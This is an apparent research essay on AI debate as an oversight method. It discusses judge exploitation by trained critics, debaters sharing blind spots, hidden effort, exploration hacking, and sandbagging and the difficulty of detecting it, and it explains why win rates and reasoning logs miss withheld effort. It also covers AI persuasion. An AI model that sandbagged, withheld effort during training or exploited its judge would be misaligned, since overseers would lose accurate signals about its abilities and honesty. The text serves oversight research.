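Two copies of one model share the same beliefs, so when they debate, one often defends a position it accepts and the other a position it rejects. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested how much this matters. They put 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated each other from both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed.

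Some of this effect may come from the judge. When Carro and colleagues repeated a debate with different models or with the sides swapped, the judge chose the same position about 85% of the time, and they infer that its own beliefs played a large part. If the judge, Haiku, shares many beliefs with the debaters, which seems likely for models trained on similar text, a debater defending its own belief would often win because the judge already agreed, even if it argued no better than its opponent. This fits the finding that another model rated arguments against a debater's beliefs higher for clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues explain those ratings differently, suggesting that defending a position the debater rejects takes more work and produces more elaborate arguments.

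Under either explanation, the answer that the model believes has an edge. This helps the honest side when the model is right and hurts it when the model is mistaken, because the copy defending the wrong answer then believes its case and the copy defending the right answer doesn't. The toy model can include this as a belief effect, b, which is added to the truth advantage when the debaters' shared belief is correct and subtracted when it is wrong. With t = 1 and no other difference between the debaters, judge accuracy is as follows.

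| Belief effect | Model is right | Model is mistaken | Average if the model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| b = 1 | 88% | 50% | 84% |
| b = 2 | 95% | 27% | 88% |

As the effect grows, average accuracy improves, but accuracy falls sharply on the questions that the model gets wrong. How bad this is depends on the purpose of the debate. A format that favours what the model believes helps if the concern is that the model knows the truth and might conceal it, but it makes errors harder to catch if the model is sincerely wrong. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the experiment could not measure how often either happens.

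When debaters choose their own sides, as the original proposal allowed, two copies of a model that can predict the judge's opinions might both choose the judge's favourite answer, leaving nobody to argue for the alternative. Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view, then asked which side they would rather defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when they weren't given the description.

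### Proposers, critics and the last word

Identical debaters can also have different jobs. A proposer has to get a whole solution right, while a critic has to find only one flaw. But the proposer chooses the solution, so it can pick one that is easy to defend. It isn't obvious in advance which role is easier, and it may depend on the judge.

The critic also doesn't choose its side. In Kenton and colleagues' training, it gained as much from sinking a correct solution as from exposing a wrong one. In some runs its instructions said to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, whichever instructions it had. The rewards also overrode an instruction to the proposer to give wrong answers, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as usual. (This was a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than a goal the model acquired in training.)

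A critic who always attacks is on the honest side only when the solution is wrong. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, the critic is defending a falsehood in three debates out of four, and that fraction rises as the proposer improves. In the toy model with t = 1, giving the critic's role an advantage of 1 lowers judge accuracy from 73% to about 60%. Giving the proposer's role the same advantage raises accuracy to 79%, but this overstates the judge's skill, because a judge who accepted every solution would be right 75% of the time and would give training no useful signal.

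Speaking order adds to the imbalance. Carro and colleagues compared simultaneous debates, in which both sides write each round's statement without seeing the other's, with sequential ones, in which the second debater reads the first's statement before replying. In five of the six pairings of models, the second debater won sequential debates far more often than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably because o3 was so much stronger that the order hardly mattered. The second speaker gets an extra opportunity to attack, and the first cannot answer its final statement.

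Simultaneous speeches remove the advantage of speaking last, which is why Carro and colleagues used them in their 2026 experiment with human judges. They don't suit a debate between a proposer and a critic, because the critic has to see the proposal first. A rebuttal round lets the proposer answer the critic, but it gives the proposer the last word.

Researchers who train models on games have met the same problem. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) notes that some roles have higher expected rewards than others even under optimal play, for instance when moving first helps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained single models to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. They kept a running average of the reward for each role and trained the model only on the difference:

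A = R − b_role

The credit the model receives (A) is the reward from one game (R) minus the average reward for that role (b_role). Suppose critics win 80% of debates, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. A critic's win earns a credit of 0.2, while a proposer's win earns 0.8. Without subtracting the average, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

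The correction keeps training from rewarding the model for being given a favourable role, but it doesn't change the judge's verdicts. If critics win 80% of debates because the judge is biased towards them, they still win 80% with the correction. In the same experiment, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training. We would expect similar win rates whether both sides improved steadily or neither improved.

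### Self-play with matching roles

Early evidence on debate training came from a format that gave both debaters the same role. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small even by 2024 standards, to debate a copy of itself on questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Each copy defended an assigned answer, and both spoke at the same time. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned on earlier verdicts.

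For each turn, the model wrote two speeches. The researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in the model's side after each one, then trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher estimate, without using the correct answers. The model won 31% of debates against other versions of itself at the start of this self-play training and 67% at the end. When copies of the model debated each other, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained version than with the starting one.

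This result supports the equality argument, because both sides improved together and the judge became more accurate. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories. The researchers also trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent. They too won more often after training, but the judge became no better at telling when they were right.

Debaters seem to have helped judges little by exposing each other's errors. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading a separate case for each side and 68% after hearing one consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides. If weak models rarely refute each other, their debates are little evidence of whether stronger models would be equally good at refuting each other.

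### Kenton and colleagues' proposer and critic

Kenton and colleagues trained much stronger debaters in unequal roles. The debaters' model was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them on its own, and the proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

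The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run where they rewarded correct answers directly. That run shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy of solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed 45% of the gap between an imperfect judge and a perfect one. The percentage is rough because the gap is less than five points and the comparison with correct answers comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics overstate certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

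The effect on the judge is more impressive. The researchers measured how closely its verdicts tracked the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't reward a judge for accepting everything. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic, as the proposer learned to exploit the judge, but stayed stable for much longer with one. That stability matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

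A weaker judge benefited more from the exchange. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than fifty words, its reliability fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the proposer could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, solutions were nearly as accurate as under the normal judge with a critique alone. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge. Both debaters still learned to exploit the weakened judge, so their arguments did not become especially honest even though the verdicts improved.

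The shared weights produced none of this balance. In preliminary experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers then penalised critiques and rebuttals that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but they did not limit the proposer's original solution. Even at 150 words the critic could occasionally dominate, although the accuracy of the solutions did not fall. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them.

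The limits may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error, which can take more than 150 words. Another experiment suggests that explaining errors is harder than detecting them. The researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic with the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for that alone, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. A model can therefore correctly classify a solution as wrong and still be a weak advocate for that conclusion.

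Stable win rates couldn't show whether both roles were improving, so Kenton and colleagues matched proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier and later stages. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently. In preliminary experiments, critics that did not train alongside the proposer gave no better results than having no critic. This suggests that joint training is essential, but in the best-of-N experiment described earlier, an ordinary critic helped and strengthening it added almost nothing.

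### Better answers from worse verdicts

In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. But the critic learned to exploit the judge, so the judge rejected more and more of the correct solutions. This also happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

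Solutions could improve while verdicts got worse because a proposer can learn even from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as it rejects wrong ones slightly more often. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the proposer's expected reward is still three times as high when it is right. Someone who wanted only a well-trained proposer might accept this, but a court could not, because the purpose of a trial is to reach a correct verdict, and neither could anyone who planned to use the trained critic to check new answers.

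Several differences might explain why Kenton and colleagues' judge held up better. Kenton and colleagues point to their harder problems and more capable models. They also point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning. Wells and colleagues also gave the critic the final statement, while Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to a short one. Neither experiment varied these features separately enough to show which mattered most, and Wells and colleagues' published results come from a single random seed.

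Guan and Hou's attempt to train prover-estimator debaters shows another way training can fall short of theory. They used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and based the rewards on those in the protocol. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting point. Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have a good equilibrium that training does not find. They attribute this to the structure of the training problem rather than the models' size, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The provers often produced subclaims with little connection to the original claim, and larger models might not do that. Their result does show that identical starting weights and carefully designed rewards aren't enough to ensure that training finds a good equilibrium.

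Debaters would still have an incentive to exploit the judge if a person replaced the AI judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, the few people who mentioned the bias in one side's speeches still chose that side about as often as everyone else did.

### Copies with the same blind spots

Even if self-play makes debaters equally skilled, they share the same misunderstandings. If the model misunderstands a theorem, the proposer uses it wrongly, the critic doesn't notice, and the judge hears no objection to the faulty step. The closest human case is Elizabeth Barnes's debate with herself about the two water pipes, in which she missed a flaw that a second physicist might have found.

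Copies can still catch some of each other's errors. In one of Kenton and colleagues' debates, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It found a condition that every valid solution must meet, assumed the condition was sufficient, and gave a value that no valid solution reaches. The critic, which had the same weights, pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled correctly. The model could evidently tell a necessary condition from a sufficient one, but failed to do so when writing the solution. A second copy is good at catching slips like this but poor at catching a mistaken belief, which both copies would share.

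Training against a different model may not solve the problem, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other research and because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

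The size of the correlation matters a good deal. Suppose that each of two debaters has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. The chance that both miss it is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is 20% and r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, both debaters miss the flaw 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure is about 7%, and with 0.77 it is about 16%. Two copies with exactly the same blind spots would both miss it 20% of the time, so the second copy would add nothing. No one has measured this correlation for debaters, so the forecasting figure is only a stand-in.

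The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or underlying design. Even mixed panels of judges may have little diversity. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

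Some evidence suggests that mixing models helps anyway. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues had groups of AI judges deliberate after a debate. In single-model groups, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than minority judges with the wrong answer corrected theirs. In mixed-model groups, the pattern reversed. These judges were discussing a verdict and were not trained debaters, but the result casts doubt on the premise that truth wins among equals.

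Using different models as debaters also makes the advocates unequal again. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 tournament, o3 won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates against the other three models. A developer can choose between equal copies that share blind spots and different models that are somewhat more independent but may be unequal. Opposing lawyers have different training and experience, so they are more independent of each other than two copies of a model are. The human experiments with opposing advocates may therefore overstate how often an AI critic would notice the proposer's mistake. A critic that shares the proposer's misconception may be no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no advantage for debate in that case.

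### Balancing the roles as well as the advocates

The lesson from human advocates that applies best to AI debaters is that a fair procedure requires more than evenly matched advocates. In an American federal criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but it also speaks both first and last in the closing arguments. Neither rule depends on how good the lawyers are. Similarly, in OpenAI's physics debates, equally able debaters still produced wrong verdicts until the researchers changed what each side could do. An objection that nobody can answer, or a judge's preference for one kind of speech, gives a model an advantage in the same way it gives a person one.

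The right debate rules are unlikely to stay right as the debaters train. A court can keep the same speaking order for generations, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments the critic came to dominate as training taught it what the judge rewarded. When they trained on a fifth of the original problems, learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. A rule that balances two untrained copies may therefore fail after training.

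Developers can check for an imbalance between the debaters by tracking how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers. The two rates should stay far apart. If both fall, the critic's role has become too strong, and if both rise, the proposer's has. Wells and colleagues' proposer kept improving while the judge rejected more of its correct solutions, so measuring only the accuracy of its answers would have missed the imbalance. A win rate near 50% is also a poor target, because if the proposer is right 75% of the time, a critic that wins half the debates must be defeating some correct solutions.

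## Effort that nobody can see

A critic that loses to a flawed solution may have missed the flaw, or it may have been able to find the flaw but left it out. The judge reads the same transcript either way. Hidden effort is a gap the judge cannot observe between what an advocate could do and what it does. It is easy to confuse with low ability, where the advocate is already doing all it can, and with a hard side of the case, where even a strong advocate trying its hardest would often lose. All three lead to lost debates, but only the gap in effort can disappear as soon as the advocate has a reason to try.

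### Paying advocates to win

Economists have a well-known argument for giving each side its own advocate when nobody can check how hard anyone worked. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) introduced it, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates it compactly. A decision maker must choose policy A, policy B or no change. She picks A if she sees evidence only for A, B if she sees evidence only for B, and no change if she sees evidence for both or neither. She can't write a contract about effort or the quality of evidence, because no court could verify either, so she can only tie pay to the decision.

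Suppose the decision maker hires one investigator to look into both policies and pays a prize for any change. If the investigator finds evidence for both, the findings cancel out and the investigator earns nothing, the same as if she had not searched. If each search costs 1 and succeeds 25% of the time, the prize must be 8 to make the second search worthwhile, and the decision maker expects to pay 3 in total. With two advocates, each paid only if her own policy wins, a prize of about 5.3 is enough, and the expected total is 2, which equals the cost of the searches. If each search succeeds half the time, no prize will make a single investigator do both, because the second search is as likely to cancel a success as to create one.

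*Conflicting tasks and moral hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) found the same problem in a laboratory experiment. When two tasks conflicted, participants put effort into both significantly less often if one person was responsible for both than if two people had one each.

This is a good argument for debate over asking a single AI system for a balanced report, but it explains only why advocates search for evidence, not why anyone should believe them. In Beniers and colleagues' version, agents cannot forge or conceal evidence, whereas an AI debater can do both.

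An advocate can also lose the incentive to search partway through. Beniers and colleagues show that once one side has found evidence, the other may stop looking, because the best outcome it can still get is no change, which earns it nothing. A debate between two answers has no such middle outcome, but a debater that expects to lose no matter what it finds has just as little reason to continue. The law students in Lind and colleagues' experiment searched harder when the facts went against them, perhaps because they thought they could still win.

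Unequal stakes do more damage. In *Searching for evidence*, Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach (2019) model a firm that wants a merger approved and a regulator who gains much less from blocking it. The regulator may not search for evidence at all, so the judge hears only from the firm. Cutting the number of issues from three to two can make the regulator search, because it reduces the firm's advantage. In debate training, both sides usually earn the same reward for winning, so this problem arises only if something besides the reward also shapes what the model does. Training a model to be honest could do this by making it reluctant to lie, and so could a goal the developer never intended.

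### Lawyers on flat fees

Changes in how courts pay lawyers give some idea of how much lawyers' effort responds to incentives. In 2017, North Carolina required six counties to switch from paying appointed defence lawyers by the hour to paying them a flat fee per case. The state set the fees from lawyers' average hours, so expected pay stayed about the same, but lawyers no longer earned anything for an extra hour of work. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compared these counties with others that kept hourly pay.

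| Outcome | Change after the switch to flat fees |
|---|---|
| Convicted | +4.7 points (11%) |
| Jailed or imprisoned | +4.6 points (37%) |
| Charges dismissed or reduced | −3.7 points (5%) |
| Hours the lawyer reported | −11% |
| Time to close the case | −25% |
| Case closed on the day lawyer and client first met | +4.3 points (36%) |

The rise in convictions came from more guilty pleas. Lee found no significant change in which lawyers took the cases, so the most likely cause is that the same lawyers did less work. They also cut their hours more for minority defendants than for other clients.

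Lee couldn't observe effort directly, and reported hours are a poor substitute. South Carolina had made a similar change in 2012, from paying $50 or $75 an hour to paying $900 a case. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Schwall (2017) found that average reported hours fell by half, from 17.2 to 8.5, among lawyers who worked under both systems. Hours in court, which are harder to invent because the judge is there too, fell by only 39%, so Schwall suspects that lawyers had padded their hours out of court. According to Lee, later work by Schwall found no effect on South Carolina defendants' outcomes. So an 11% fall in reported hours came with much worse results in the state Lee studied, while South Carolina's much larger fall came with no detectable harm, possibly because some of the lost hours had never been worked and others had been wasted.

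Defendants with appointed lawyers are more likely to be convicted and jailed than those with privately hired ones. This could be because weaker lawyers take appointed work, or because the pay leads lawyers to put less effort into it. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021), in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, concluded that weaker lawyers taking appointed work was not the main reason. Low effort therefore remains a possible explanation, though differences between the cases also matter.

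None of these lawyers was paid according to the outcome, an arrangement most American states forbid in criminal defence. The flat-fee studies therefore show what happens when neither extra work nor a better result brings extra pay. A debater in training is in nearly the opposite position, because its reward depends entirely on the verdict. The pay studies are therefore weak evidence about effort during debate training. They are more relevant if the developer later stops training and the model debates with no reward at stake.

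Rewarding people for results does seem to help. *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2018) reports an experiment with 754 participants, most of whom overcame the problem of hidden effort when their contracts could depend on the outcome. But the outcome in a debate is the judge's verdict, so the reward encourages debaters to work at winning, whether or not their side is right.

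### What a log can record

A developer can record exactly how long each debater ran and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it produced. No court can do this for a lawyer's thinking. The log prevents debaters from overstating how long they worked, but it doesn't show whether the work was useful, because a typical language model uses about as much computing power on a useless token as on a useful one. Schwall describes a similar problem with paying lawyers by the task. If the state pays for each motion to exclude evidence, a lawyer can file a generic one after twenty minutes, and the record will look the same as if she had spent hours on a careful argument. Likewise, a developer who rewarded critics for the number of objections they raised would probably get many objections, but not necessarily careful ones.

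Developers can often also read a model's written reasoning. This is much closer to seeing effort, but it can make effort look greater or smaller than it was. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models led to believe they were under evaluation underperformed more. On programming tasks, however, they wrote that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code, so someone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly recorded a lack of effort.

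### Exploration hacking

Rewarding wins makes a debater try harder only if some of its attempts during training show more effort than others. Reward can't reinforce a counterargument that the model never produces in those attempts. In the extreme case, all the attempts are identical and get the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

Exploration hacking is when a model strategically alters what it tries during training to influence how training affects it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two conditions. The model must almost never produce the behaviour the developer wants to reinforce on a substantial part of the training questions. It must also be capable of that behaviour, which might show up when someone rewords the question or slightly changes the model's weights. Developers can test this second condition to distinguish withheld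 effort from low ability, but there is no equivalent way to test a human lawyer.

Withheld effort is especially hard to detect in AI debate because both debaters may be copies of one model. A lawyer who holds back loses to an opponent who doesn't. But if both copies leave out the same argument, each still wins half its debates, so the omission doesn't show in the win rates.

The most detailed account of why this matters is Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It has four main claims:

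1. Debate training has brought the model close to the best possible play.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small once the model is in use.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

Exploration hacking undermines the opening claim, and the rest depend on it. Buhl and colleagues state that debate training can limit the share of bad outputs only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform during training. They therefore require an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Nobody yet knows how to get one. In an online version of the sketch, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this a major gap. It also describes its view that exploration hacking is the main way for this step to fail as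 "mostly a hunch", and leaves the space for evidence blank. (*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) has a broader complaint, that safety cases of this type have drifted from established practice in safety-critical industries.)

Buhl and colleagues suggest some tests. A developer could use best-of-N with a trusted model to set a minimum that the debater should reach. It could also freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater was already playing as well as possible, its rewards shouldn't fall much. This second test can fail when the opponent is a copy of the same model, because an opponent that also avoids the winning argument will make the frozen debater look better than it is.

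### Measuring deliberate underperformance

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". Current models can almost certainly do it when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took a general knowledge test and were then asked to hit a lower target score. The models that were better at following instructions were also better at hitting the target.

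It is harder to establish whether models underperform without being told to. Jang and colleagues found that leading models with enough information about their training sometimes reason explicitly about holding back their exploration. They do so more often when they pick up that information from their surroundings than when the developer states it. The models could work out a strategy, but they showed much less tendency to act on one. *Propensities Please* (2026) instead examines whether a model would underperform under suitable conditions, whatever it did on a particular test. However, the instructions in its sandbagging scenario tell the model to underperform, so the result can't show how often a model would choose to.

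Psychologists use two-choice questions to test for faked memory loss. Someone who can't remember will get about half of them right by guessing. A score of 35 or less out of 100 would happen by luck less than 0.2% of the time, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. Cacioli's *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform. None of the 12 combinations tested produced a score significantly below chance, according to the follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). People faking memory loss reliably avoid the right answer, but the models seem to have favoured certain positions in the list of options instead. The test would be hard to apply to debaters in any case, because arguments can't be scored against chance.

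*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic detection exercise, a contest organised at the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. Another team had to identify the underperforming models. After 160 hours of work, it had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

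Restoring the models' performance was much easier than identifying which ones were underperforming on purpose. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question returned those models to their full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

Jang and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They trained models to resist reinforcement learning, and the models succeeded, but automated monitors could detect them, and brief training on good examples restored their abilities. The results probably differ because the contest had a team working to mislead the auditors, whereas Jang and colleagues' models followed fairly simple strategies. Both experiments used models that researchers had trained to underperform, so neither shows how often the problem arises without such training, and neither involved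 a debate.

Restoring a model's full performance may also be harder in debate than on a test. The demonstrations in the auditing contest came from a stronger model, and demonstrations from a different test didn't work. A developer that suspects its best debater of holding back would need an example of the argument the debater is leaving out, and may have nobody who can write one.

### Two explanations for a 75% win rate

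Suppose the honest side wins 75% of debates. In the contest formula, a truth weight of 3 and equal effort would produce this figure. So would a truth weight of 1, meaning that being right is no help, if the dishonest side tries a third as hard, because 1 / (1 + ⅓) is also 75%. In the first case, the judge can expect to be right 75% of the time even against a determined liar. In the second, accuracy will drop to 50% once the dishonest side tries as hard as the honest side.

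The table compares the honest side's win rate under three explanations. In the last column, one particular debater is lazy, and it happened to have the wrong answer in the original debates.

| Test | Truth weight 3, equal effort | Truth weight 1, whoever is lying tries a third as hard | Truth weight 1, one debater always tries a third as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debates | 75% | 75% | 75% |
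| Same debates, run again | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Sides swapped | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Liar gets three times the resources | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both sides try their hardest | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Rerunning the debates doesn't show which explanation is right, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a number that is consistent with all of them. Extra resources don't help either, because the formula contains only the product of truth weight and relative effort.

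Swapping sides exposes a debater that is lazy whichever answer it defends. If its opponent has 3 to 1 odds of winning from either side, the honest side's odds are 3 when the opponent is honest and ⅓ when the lazy debater is. The truth weight is the square root of the product of these odds, which is 1. But swapping cannot expose a debater that tries less hard only when it is lying. That seems the likelier problem for language models, since developers train them to be honest. Michael and colleagues suspected GPT-4 of this.

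This casts some doubt on evidence that earlier sections treated as showing a truth advantage. Khan and colleagues' ratings for defending right and wrong answers could differ because the truth is easier to defend, because debaters try less hard when defending wrong answers, or both. Swapping sides wouldn't show which.

Only the last row separates a real truth advantage from both kinds of laziness, and rewarding wins is the natural way to create the conditions it describes. In Katz's model, debaters who care only about the verdict and have equal stakes make equal effort, whoever is right. A developer could train the debaters to win and see whether the one arguing for the wrong answer still loses 75% of the time. Some evidence suggests that rewards can change effort in this way, since in Kenton and colleagues' experiment they overrode an instruction to give wrong answers. But a model that never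 tries its better lies during training will keep losing 75% of the time, and the developer will conclude that truth has an advantage. So rewarding wins answers the question only if something like Buhl and colleagues' exploration guarantee already holds.

Laziness on the honest side is at least as worrying, because a developer could easily put the lost debates down to hard questions.

### Duties, reputation and ineffective counsel

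The legal profession has never been able to observe effort either, and relies on several substitutes. One is the duty, in the American Bar Association's model rules, to represent a client zealously within the law, whether or not the lawyer thinks the client is guilty. An AI developer can write the same duty into a debater's instructions or train the model to follow it. Lawyers' experience suggests that this alone probably won't help much. North Carolina's lawyers had the same duty before and after the change in fees, but their clients did worse after it.

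Reputation encourages effort better when someone can see the work. Schwall points out that lawyers appear repeatedly before the same judges, who may treat them less favourably in future if they waste the court's time. An AI debater's record can be far longer than any lawyer's, and it covers every copy of the model. But the record shows only results, so a model that always holds back looks the same as a weak one. A poor record also doesn't threaten a model's income, and it matters only if the developer uses it to decide which version to keep or how to train the next one.

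Claims of ineffective counsel have the most useful counterpart in AI debate. Under *Strickland v. Washington*, a 1984 decision of the US Supreme Court, a convicted defendant must show that the lawyer's work fell below an acceptable standard and that the result would otherwise have been different. Courts can only guess at the second part, because they can't rerun the trial with a better lawyer and everything else unchanged. A developer can rerun a debate with the same question, opening argument and judge, replacing the suspect critic with a weaker but trusted model and choosing the best of fifty critiques. If that critique exposes a real flaw that the original critic never mentioned, the developer learns that the verdict might have changed and that a weaker model could find the flaw, but not whether the original critic overlooked it or withheld it. If the trusted model finds nothing, the developer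 learns much less, because there may still be a flaw that only the stronger critic could have found.

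## Persuasion beyond the human range

A debater that does everything it can to win may do little to help the judge. Persuasiveness is the ability to move a judge towards an answer, right or wrong, while clarity is the ability to make a true case easier to recognise. A win rate alone doesn't show whether a debater is clear, like a good teacher, or only persuasive, like a good con artist.

Suppose that an adviser discusses many questions with a judge and argues for the correct answer half the time. Let c be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and w the share of wrong ones. The adviser's persuasiveness is the average of c and w. The judge's accuracy is

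accuracy = ½ + (c − w) / 2

Accuracy depends only on the difference between c and w. An adviser who becomes ten points more persuasive when arguing for both right and wrong answers will win more often, but the judge's accuracy will stay the same.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, collected the data needed to separate the two. They paid people for correct answers to two-option quiz questions, and paid others to persuade them to choose an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person, and others worked alone.

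| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 70.2% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Claude's advice made a difference of 27 points and the human persuaders' 16, yet average accuracy hardly changed. People also followed Claude's advice more often than the humans', by 3.5 points when the advice was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong. The gap was probably smaller for right answers partly because people already followed 85% of the correct human advice, which left little room to do better.

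Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start, and people who confidently rejected one of its wrong answers followed its advice less afterwards. Someone who judges many debates might become wary in the same way, but an AI judge can't do so if it stays fixed during training.

### Elite debaters against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far AI persuasion exceeds the best human efforts. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for up to ten turns, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change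 among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, with instructions to rely on facts and evidence. Their human rivals came from five groups.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
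| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

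The coaching lasted another eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in it. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The table makes coaching look even less useful than it was, because it compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment and the other groups with an average across experiments. Against the AI in their own experiment, the uncoached debaters trailed by 6.0 points.)

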